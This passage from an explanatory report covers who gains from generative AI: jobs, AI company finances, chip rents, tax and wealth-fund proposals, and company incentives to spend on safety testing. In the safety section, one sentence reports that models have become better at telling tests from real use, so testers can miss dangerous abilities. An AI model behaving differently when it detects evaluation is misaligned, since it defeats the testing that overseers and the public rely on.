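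*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) found a similar pattern in résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms. The study counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 8% relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer people, while senior employment did not fall.

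Other explanations remain possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison within employers accounts for company-wide cutbacks, but it can't fully exclude the possibility that companies cut junior programmers in particular for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also have been changing in other ways.

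Researchers who look at the whole labor market have found little effect from AI. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread. In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but they did find tentative evidence that young people were finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations.

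These results are compatible. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their number would change total employment by only 0.4%, which is easy to miss. A firm that stops hiring juniors also leaves no record of a layoff, and the people it would have hired may become teachers or stay at university without being counted as displaced.

Freelancers have no employer to absorb a fall in demand, and their losses appeared sooner. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators, including those with strong records, lost work and earnings after ChatGPT and similar tools came out. Monthly earnings of affected writers and editors on one large platform fell by about 5%.

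Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar assessment in November 2026. He described "relatively little displacement" so far but saw signs that AI is replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Most of the studies end in 2024 or 2025, however, so they provide little evidence about the more capable agents that companies began using in 2026.

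### Following one dollar

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's amended prospectus, that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a company-research site, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion. For each dollar it received from a customer such as the accounting firm, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure and about 45 cents on everything else, for a loss of 3 cents.

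About 12 of those 45 cents were a noncash charge for matching donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about 8 cents instead of a loss. The 58 cents pays for developing future models as well as answering the accounting firm's questions, so it overstates the cost of serving this customer.

The computing money goes to cloud companies and other data center owners, which spend it on chips, buildings, electricity and staff, and keep the rest. The split is not public. If, for illustration, half of the 58 cents were paid to Nvidia for chips, Nvidia would receive 29 cents. About 16 of those cents would be profit at the margin of its latest quarter, when it earned $65.3 billion of net income on $115.8 billion of revenue (56%). In practice, some of the chips are Google's and Amazon's own designs, and those companies keep the margin on them.

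Some of the money that reaches Nvidia comes from investors in AI companies rather than from those companies' customers. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference. Their money has helped pay for chips and let users have AI for less than it costs to provide. If investors never earn it back, they will have heavily subsidized chip makers and users.

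The accounting firm gains only if AI saves it more than a dollar. Many firms are unsure that it does. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, many of which found the savings disappointing. It also quotes Sam Altman calling concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Some companies that save time with AI haven't decided who should benefit from it. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains* that AI saves employees of the job site Indeed six hours a week, which the company hopes they will spend on more inventive work. Employees would benefit if they enjoyed that work more, but this is not a raise or a shorter week. Amanda Poole, head of personnel at the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, asked how much of a 20% productivity gain the company should keep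 and how much it should give back, and answered, "We haven't solved it".

### What keeps a rent and what erodes it

Nvidia's profit margin is largely economic rent. Many companies want advanced chips, but few can design good ones and even fewer can manufacture them, so buyers bid up the price. A new factory takes years to build, which protects the rent for longer than a patent on an easily copied idea would.

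Computing was scarce in the third quarter, and Anthropic needed more than it had reserved, so it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72, from $2.08 in the second quarter. Sales grew, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss. Owners of data centers collected much of the benefit from the increased demand for Anthropic's product.

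Long contracts protect a developer from such prices, but they also guarantee suppliers sales for years ahead. Anthropic has now committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, though not all of these commitments are equally firm. According to the investor site inter.capital, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if computing became cheap, and SpaceX could leave if another buyer offered more.

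Anthropic also divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A buyer that can run its models on any of the three can bargain harder, and Nvidia's margin should shrink if more buyers can do this.

A developer's own rent depends on having a better model than its rivals, and that advantage doesn't last long. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best one on sale. The accounting firm might pay a great deal for the only model that gets difficult tax questions right. Three months later, it can probably get the same answers from a free model on rented computers, so the developer must cut its price or offer something better.

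The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of running a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Customers received nearly all of that gain. Developers still earn more because customers keep moving to the newest models and use far more tokens.

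The cloud companies have a stronger position than developers without a cloud business. Marciniak describes how a company that already owns a cloud platform and popular software can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread its costs over many products, and offer its own model to existing customers. Cheaper models and rented computing make it easier for newcomers to start, but they still depend on the same few suppliers of chips and data centers.

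Barr thinks the division of the gains depends heavily on which of these forces is stronger. With enough competition, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared". If a handful of companies dominate instead, their owners would collect more of the income and small businesses might struggle to get comparable tools. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he said competition had kept access fairly broad so far. His claim seems right for models, but much less so for chips.

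### What users gain, and Nordhaus's estimate

Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to measure the consumer surplus from AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million users. The main developers earned only about $7 billion in revenue from US users that year.

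The estimate is rough. People tend to name a high price when asked what they would accept to give something up, and someone who loses access to one chatbot for a month might use a search engine instead. The estimate also leaves out harms, such as those from bad answers to medical questions. But even if the true figure were a third as large, users would have gained several times what they paid.

A large gain for users would fit the historical pattern. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created with new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He compared productivity growth with profits. Prices fell along with costs, so profits didn't rise as much as they would have if innovators had kept the benefit. An inventor earns a high margin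 at first, but the margin shrinks as rivals copy the idea.

Chip makers seem to be keeping a much larger share of the value they create than the historical average of 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated. Nvidia's profit at its latest rate is about $260 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of the value its chips create, the value would be about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of US GDP, and nobody has found gains anywhere near this size. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Nordhaus averaged over the whole economy and over an innovation's whole life, while Nvidia is in its best years and its customers are paying now for benefits they expect later. Even so, Nvidia's share would have to shrink a great deal to reach the historical average.

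AI might stay different for two reasons. Copying most inventions takes knowledge, but competing at the frontier of AI also takes tens of billions of dollars of equipment. And a developer whose models speed up its own research might build each new generation before rivals have caught up with the last, and so keep a lead that an ordinary inventor would lose. So far, however, rivals have caught up within months, and the price of older abilities has fallen about as fast as any price in history.

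Nordhaus's result also doesn't show that workers gain overall, because it covers only the split between innovators and everyone else. The consumers who receive 98% of the value include an accountant who loses a $60,000 job and pays $200 less for a tax return. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether the firms that now keep 71 cents of each added dollar will go on keeping it or lose it to competition. If they lose it, most of the money will go to their customers, and workers will benefit mainly as consumers.

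### Who owns the shares, and in which countries

Profit reaches people through the shares they own. The Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances* found that about 58% of US families owned shares in 2022, many of them only through a retirement account. The richest 10% hold close to nine-tenths of all shares owned by households, and the poorer half hold about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's data on household wealth. If AI profit were divided in proportion to these holdings, the poorer half would get about $1 of every $100.

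Most households could not buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, while their value was rising fastest, because both companies were private. The early gains went to founders, employees, investment funds and business partners. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing, so they earn money from its computing purchases and gain when its shares rise.

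How much each country gains depends on its place in the supply chain. The leading Western developers and Nvidia are American, but factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to US GDP, because the purchase counts as investment but the same amount is subtracted as an import. The income from making the server goes abroad. Taiwan's economy grew more than 8% in 2025, its fastest rate in fifteen years.

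Countries that use AI but don't build it can still gain from it, but rich countries use it more. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The International Monetary Fund's *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) calculated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, which have fewer jobs that AI can help with, are less prepared for it and have less access to it.

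Poorer countries that sell office work to richer ones may also have more to lose from automation. Most of the 5,172 support agents whose output rose 15% were in the Philippines, answering customers' questions for an American software company. With AI as an assistant, they kept their jobs and got better at them. If AI answered the customers by itself, the Philippines would lose those wages, and the money would go to companies that its government may have no power to tax.

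## Proposals for sharing the gains

A country that loses wages to automation, as the Philippines might, needs a new source of money to support the affected workers. The main proposals differ in who pays and what triggers the payments.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives it | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Companies and investors | A profit, or a sale of shares at a gain | Government | Early profits are small, or companies book them abroad |
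| Token tax | Buyers and sellers of AI | Each paid use of a model | Government | It discourages useful work too |
| Public wealth fund | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the government buys the shares | A law or a deal that transfers shares | The public | Shares fall, or the government protects companies it owns |
| Personal capital accounts | Taxpayers, or companies that give shares | Opening an account | Account holders | Savings grow too slowly |
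| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | Losing a job, high unemployment, or nothing at all | Displaced workers, or everyone | Too expensive, or too slow to arrive |
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | Profit above a set share of world output | Whoever the agreement names | Companies don't sign, or never earn enough |

### Taxes on profits and capital

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than capital income, so automation can shrink their revenue while the economy grows. Suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits. When the accounting firm lays off five people and its owners keep the gain, the government loses $90,000 a year in tax on wages and collects $40,000 more from the owners. Even if the AI supplier's whole $100,000 fee were profit, the government would collect only another $20,000.

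In a policy paper quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI proposes relying more on "capital-based revenues", such as higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. Tabarrok would shift taxes from wages to consumption. If workers earn 45% of income and do about 45% of the spending, each dollar shifted saves them 55 cents, so shifting 5% of GDP saves them 2.75% of GDP. This helps people who still earn wages, but a laid-off accountant would pay more consumption tax and gain nothing from the cut in wage taxes. Tabarrok therefore accepts that unemployed people would still need payments.

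A common objection is that capital will move abroad. Much of the profit from AI comes from software and know-how, which a company can assign on paper to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) summarizes a remedy from the tax expert David Gamage. Governments would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business, and each country would tax a share of the profit equal to its share of the customers. A developer with $10 billion of profit and 40% of its sales in the US would owe US tax on $4 billion, wherever it booked the profit or located its data centers.

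Companies could still respond to a tax on profits by building less. A government can limit this by letting them deduct investment immediately, as US law already does for many AI systems. At a 25% tax rate, the government then in effect pays a quarter of the cost and takes a quarter of the return, so a project that was worth building before tax is still worth building. The tax falls mainly on rent, which is profit beyond what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. But companies that invest as heavily as AI developers do now would pay little tax for years.

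Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less worried about slowing growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that powerful AI could make growth so strong that the hard part would be sharing it. He may be right, but a government that sets high taxes before the growth arrives is relying on a forecast from someone whose company sells AI.

### A tax on AI use

A token tax is a surcharge on each use of a model, which the seller collects when the customer pays. *Token Taxes* recommends it partly because the money goes to the country where people use the AI, so a developer can't avoid the tax by moving its servers. Auditors would first check token counts from outside and could then inspect the developer's own systems. The tax would not help the Philippines, because the software company buying the tokens would be in America, so the revenue would go there too.

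A token tax is partly meant to slow adoption. In a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco because it would discourage excessive use (reported by Zhao for Wallstreetcn). The tax would prevent so-so automation but let very productive automation go ahead. With a 20% tax, the accounting firm's AI bill would rise from $100,000 to $120,000, still far below the $300,000 it saves in wages, so it would automate anyway. If the AI had cost $290,000, the tax would raise the bill to $348,000, and the firm would keep its five employees.

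But a nurse who uses AI to draft discharge instructions pays the same 20%, even though she has replaced nobody. The choice between a fixed charge and a percentage also matters, because the price of any given level of AI ability falls fast. For a model as good as the original ChatGPT, a fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens would have been 0.5% of the price in late 2022 and more than 140% about two years later. A percentage avoids that problem, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers buys no tokens, so it would pay nothing.

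The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest taxing computing hardware instead if AI systems themselves ever become major consumers of the economy's resources. They accept that this would distort investment. Anthropic says taxes of this kind deserve serious study even though they would cut its own revenue.

A token tax could not pay for much at the current scale. A 20% tax on all of Anthropic's sales, at their third-quarter 2026 rate, would raise about $14 billion a year. Restoring cognitive workers' income in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would take 9% of GDP, or nearly $3 trillion in today's economy. AI companies would sell far more in that scenario, but the tax would have to raise about 200 times as much.

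### Which taxes work, and when

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that the right tax depends on how productive AI has become and on whether its makers compete. The paper sorts workers into three groups. Customer-service staff and routine coders do work that AI can replace. Engineers and researchers build AI and are also in demand in other industries. Doctors and teachers neither build AI nor do work it can replace, and their wages rise in line with GDP.

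Employers can choose between AI and a replaceable worker, so that worker's wage can't stay above the price of AI that does the same job. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and the wage falls with it. The wages of people who build AI rise faster than GDP, because AI companies and everyone else bid for them. In the simplest version, with only these two groups, equally large, and AI built entirely by the second,

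builder's wage ÷ replaceable worker's wage = A

where A is the productivity of AI, set to 1 at the point where firms begin to use it. The table works through Jackson and Kanik's equations for this case, with both wages starting at 100.

| AI productivity (A) | Replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Total output | Tax on builders that restores the lost wages | Tax on builders that shares the gain equally |
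| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 125 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 167 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 213 | 19% | 47% |

Restoring the lost wages requires a tax rate that peaks at 25% and then falls, because the builders' income grows faster than the loss. But sharing the gain equally requires a rate that keeps rising. Whether a government should raise or lower the tax as AI improves therefore depends on which goal it chooses.

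Workers who retrain to build AI earn more, but retraining doesn't change the ratio between builders' wages and those of workers AI can replace. As more people learn to build AI, builders' wages fall, which makes AI cheaper and lowers the wages of the remaining replaceable workers in the same proportion.

If a single company sells AI, it charges more than competing sellers would, so fewer firms adopt AI. Replaceable workers then lose less, but the economy also produces less. A tax on the monopolist's profit alone can't compensate these workers at first, because their wages fall before much profit appears. In the simplest version of the model, the profit covers their loss only once A reaches about 5.9, and until then the government must also tax the builders. Jackson and Kanik find that workers do best, after taxes and transfers, if the government caps the price of AI at the competitive level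 or takes all of the monopoly profit.

The last result depends on the generous assumptions that a company keeping none of its profit would still produce as if it faced competition, and that AI would improve at the same pace whatever the tax. In practice, investors would hardly pay for the next training run if they got none of the profit. People in the model also work the same hours at any tax rate, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output.

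The finding about timing is more useful because it fits the financial accounts of real companies. Nvidia makes far more profit than Anthropic, so a profit tax on model developers alone would miss most of the money. Jackson and Kanik say their tax on builders should be read to include the owners of scarce inputs such as computing infrastructure, energy and land.

### Public funds and personal accounts

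A public wealth fund would collect a share of the gains by owning stock in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a federal fund, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A seven-member commission would run the fund, and the public would receive direct payments as its holdings grew. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also lists housing and other public needs as uses for the money. The Congressional Research Service warns that shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

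OpenAI has discussed a much smaller version, in which it would give the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Other American AI companies would contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend, according to a Norwegian summary in Teknisk Ukeblad. The talks were at an early stage. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $43 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get $5 a year from OpenAI's stake.

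Even a large fund would replace only a little of what people earn from work. If it held half of a group of AI companies worth $10 trillion, a 4% payout would come to $200 billion a year, or nearly $600 a person. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, a figure Prospect cites in doubting that any such fund could make up for widespread job losses. But if AI replaces many workers, the companies that sell it will probably be worth far more, so the fund's shares would gain value when people most need the money. Fortune raises the risk that AI disappoints and the shares fall, but in that case fewer people should need compensation.

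Ownership also changes a government's incentives. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that a government whose fund rises in value with Nvidia's share price would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor, and would have a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. This matters for safety because a government that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a model. The Sanders bill would also give the government votes and seats on company boards, which it could use to demand either caution or dividends.

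Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) prefers accounts that belong to individuals. The federal government already opens investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, then to everyone of working age. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. But $1,000 that grows 7% a year is worth $1,225 after three years and $7,600 after thirty, so an accountant who loses a job in 2029 would get very little. Anthropic concedes this and says the accounts must come with income support.

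### Cash

Income support can reach people quickly if the government has decided in advance who qualifies. Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer training grants and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. Wage insurance had good results in US trials, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. At 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider basic income.

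Responses triggered by unemployment would miss some of the harm. In the Anthropic Institute's middle scenario, the labor share falls by four percentage points while unemployment is 4.6%, so the country would stay in the first stage. Anthropic says governments should watch wages and the labor share too, but gives no thresholds for them. It also warns that many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency payments during the pandemic.

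A universal payment needs no trigger, but it costs a lot and gives each person relatively little. Paying every US adult $1,000 a month would take about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly 10% of GDP, and an accountant laid off from a $60,000 job would receive only $12,000 a year. Paying only displaced workers could replace more of their income for the same money, but someone would have to decide who lost a job because of AI. Graduates who were never hired would have no lost wages to show. Anthropic's proposed "basic needs relief" would cover them after a documented job search.

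Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, long a supporter of basic income, now favors "universal basic compute", a personal share of AI's computing power. Someone with a business idea could use their share to pursue it. Anyone else would have to sell their share, and their income from it would rise and fall with the price of computing.

### The windfall clause

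*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers sign a binding agreement, in advance, to give away part of their profits if these ever become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. In its illustrative schedule, the rate rises in brackets, like an income tax. The table applies these rates to a world economy of $120 trillion, close to the present size.

| Part of annual profit | Share of world output | Rate | Owed on $260 billion | Owed on $2 trillion | Owed on $15 trillion |
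| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $120 billion | Under 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.4 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | – | $160 billion | $2.16 trillion |
| Above $12 trillion | Over 10% | 50% | – | – | $1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | $1.4 billion (0.5%) | $171 billion (9%) | $3.67 trillion (24%) |

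The first profit column shows Nvidia's profit at its latest rate. Nvidia is one of the most profitable companies in history, and it would owe half a percent. The clause is designed for a world in which one company earns as much as a large country, and it does not address gains spread across many companies.

That remoteness also gives a company a reason to agree, since signing costs little while a windfall looks unlikely, and it brings goodwill with employees and the public. Sharing the windfall might also weaken the incentive to race for it. But if the windfall came, a company could avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate that never signed, or by reinvesting so much that it reports little profit. Courts can enforce a contract only if somebody has the standing and the money to sue a company of that size. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open who would receive the money, and a payment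 to "humanity" needs some institution to divide it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

Neither company includes a windfall clause in its current proposals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, includes a public wealth fund, a shift toward taxing capital, benefits that follow workers between jobs, and safety nets that expand when disruption passes a set threshold. OpenAI also asks employers to turn productivity gains into better pay or shorter hours. It calls the ideas exploratory and doesn't specify tax rates. It is funding a pilot program of fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of the company.

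In October 2025, Anthropic published nine groups of other people's ideas, including token taxes and wealth funds, and said they did not necessarily represent its own positions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* overstates this by calling it an endorsement. The June 2026 framework goes further on accounts, wage insurance and unemployment benefits. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as candidates for the worst case. It says it is willing to pay its fair share but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

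Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers. Together, these equal about two days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter, the company also recorded a charge of roughly $2 billion for matching donations to charity. These sums are large, but they don't amount to a plan for displaced workers.

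Both lists contain things the companies would want anyway. OpenAI proposes a "right to AI" and faster expansion of the power grid, and Anthropic's 2025 list includes quicker permits for data centers. But one of Anthropic's proposals could reduce its own sales. If unemployment approached 10%, Anthropic would support rules that make firms replace workers more slowly, provided the rules applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

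### The postwar comparison

The economist Dean Baker thinks most new proposals for sharing the gains are unnecessary. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), he points out that US productivity grew about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, enough to more than double output per hour. This led to rapidly rising pay for most people without mass unemployment. Baker doubts that AI will match that pace, but says that if it does, the country already knows how to share the gains.

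In this account, unions did the most to spread the gains. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6% now. Baker blames the decline on laws that weakened unions, since Canada has a similar economy and had a much smaller decline. One remedy would be to send a new union's first contract to arbitration when an employer stalls. The minimum wage also rose with productivity until 1968, when unemployment was below 4%. If it had kept pace with productivity, it would now be close to $28 an hour, more than the typical worker earns. Low unemployment probably helped unions too, because employers who can't easily replace workers have to pay to keep them.

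Baker would also shorten the working week, because 150 million jobs at 40 hours provide the same hours of work as 300 million at 20. At the accounting firm, all ten people would stay and work half the hours. Finally, Baker wants governments to stop making patents and copyrights longer and stronger, because both redistribute income upward. Weaker patents would lower prices without anyone having to bargain. But they may lower prices less in AI than in medicine, because the largest rents in AI come from scarce factories and computing power.

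The reply is that these institutions worked because employers needed workers. A strike hurts a company only if the work stops. If AI could take over the accounting firm's remaining returns, the staff would have little leverage over the firm, and a higher minimum wage would give the owners another reason to replace them. Anthropic's framework makes the related argument that retraining and job matching may fail to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor.

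The strength of the reply depends on how much work still needs people. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, people do 73% of paid work in 2030. Nurses and electricians could strike as effectively as ever, and Baker's program could win them a larger share. Accountants and programmers, whom the scenario hurts most, would have much less power. Unions could help them by bargaining early for shorter hours or a share of the company's profits, while employers still need their members to make the technology work.

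## When safety pays for a company and when it does not

An AI company could share its profits generously and still spend too little on preventing accidents. Competition can make this worse, but the problem would exist even for a developer with no rivals.

### A $50 million test

A company that cares only about profit spends on safety until the last dollar saves it a dollar of expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. It therefore pays for a safety measure only if

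cost < cut in the chance of an accident × what the accident would cost the company

For society the rule is the same, except that the last term is the total harm to everyone.

Suppose a test costs a company $50 million and lets it fix a fault, which cuts the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage point. The accident would do $200 billion of harm, but the company would lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it has.

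| | Loss from the accident | Value of the test | Value minus the $50 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | $20 billion | $20 million | −$30 million |
| Society as a whole | $200 billion | $200 million | +$150 million |

The company skips the test, even though society would gain four dollars for each dollar spent. It would run the test if the price fell below $20 million, or if it had more than $50 billion to lose. It probably does run cheaper tests that remove more risk, so a company can have a large safety budget and still skip tests that are worth their cost to society.

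Real companies don't know the 0.1 figure. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. An executive who doesn't want to delay a release can find a reason to estimate that another test would have almost no benefit.

### What widens the gap

Most of the $200 billion is an externality, such as the cost to hospitals of an AI-assisted attack, and the company can ignore it unless a court or a regulator steps in.

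The gap grows when the harm is hard to trace. If victims could prove where an attack came from in only one case out of four, the company's expected loss would drop from $20 billion to $5 billion, and the test would be worth $5 million to it. Delay has a similar effect. For a company whose investors want a 10% annual return, a $20 billion bill due in ten years is equivalent to about $7.7 billion today. If the harm is both hard to trace and delayed, the test is worth less than $2 million to the company.

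Damages can also exceed what a company can pay, in which case lawyers call the company judgment-proof. If a court doubled the award from $200 billion to $400 billion, a company with $20 billion would still lose $20 billion, so the threat of a larger award wouldn't make it more careful. The biggest developers have much more to lose. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation exceeds the $200 billion award, but much of that value depends on expected future profit, and a disaster on this scale could destroy it just as the damages came due.

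*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists further reasons a company may take too little care. It may expect the government to rescue it, its managers may care mostly about this year's profit, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and other companies can copy the results.

### What customers, staff and reputation add

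In the example, the test costs $30 million more than it is worth to the company, so the company would break even if something made the test worth another $30 million. Hospitals might refuse to buy an untested model, and selling to them might bring in that much profit. Or 30 researchers might resign if the company released the model untested, and each might cost $1 million to replace.

Staff can also make harm easier to trace. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that plaintiffs draw on several whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

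A good reputation helps a company keep customers and staff after something goes wrong elsewhere. But Trout points out that AI companies partly share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole US nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident would probably hurt careful developers too. The company that causes the accident therefore bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

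### A supplier and its business customers

A developer that nobody can sue can still profit from safety, because business customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how strong this incentive is when one supplier sells an AI model to several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking, but the analysis would apply equally to accounting firms whose AI invents tax rules.

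The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm can add safety training with its own data before the firms compete for customers. When the AI makes a mistake, the firm that used it, not the supplier, directly bears the loss through fines or a damaged reputation.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the supplier uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets how expensive the remaining mistakes are. A higher β means that extra data removes mistakes faster. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the supplier's general data helps less than data from the firm's own work. Each firm tops up the supplier's training to a target level. If the supplier does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

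Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from the others. Those sales are a gain to the firm, but for the industry they only move from one member to another. In Tsoy's equations, a $1 cut in one firm's unit cost is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

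(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each firm aims for 53% more safety data than would be best for industry profit.

This isn't necessarily too much for the public. Once the benefits to the firms' customers count as well, the same five firms fall about 3% short of the best level. That calculation leaves out any harm from mistakes that the firms don't have to pay for.

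The supplier has a weaker incentive, although its training helps every client. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save each of five clients $300,000, or $1.5 million in total. The supplier has to spend the money before it negotiates, and a client can refuse to buy if it thinks the fee is too high. If bargaining gives the supplier half of the benefit, it collects $750,000 and loses $250,000 on the training. The clients together would gain by paying for the training, but each negotiates only its own fee.

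Developers usually charge businesses by the token, which makes this slightly worse. A charge on each use raises the client's cost of serving another customer, so the client can't afford to pay as much in total. In the five-firm case, a supplier collects about 43 cents of each dollar of benefit when it charges by the token, compared with 50 cents when it sells a subscription.

The supplier can also spend too much. If it does so much training that clients add none of their own, competition among those clients can push its spending above the level that is best for industry profit.

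Tsoy also finds that it may not matter whether the law holds the supplier or its clients responsible. If a government moved part of the clients' liability to the supplier, the supplier would raise its fees to match, and neither would spend more on safety. Adding liability for harm that nobody pays for now would increase safety spending if training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the extra cost would mainly make AI less profitable and leave less money for safety.

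These results come from a mathematical model, and Tsoy doesn't test them on company data. The model covers mistakes that cost the client money and are common enough that their rate falls predictably as training data grows. It excludes catastrophic risk. Within those limits, the model gives good reason to expect that developers will work hard to stop their AI from stating false tax rules, though perhaps slightly less hard than they should.

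### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that its customers don't mind or don't notice. By mid-November 2026, at least eleven US states had sued OpenAI.

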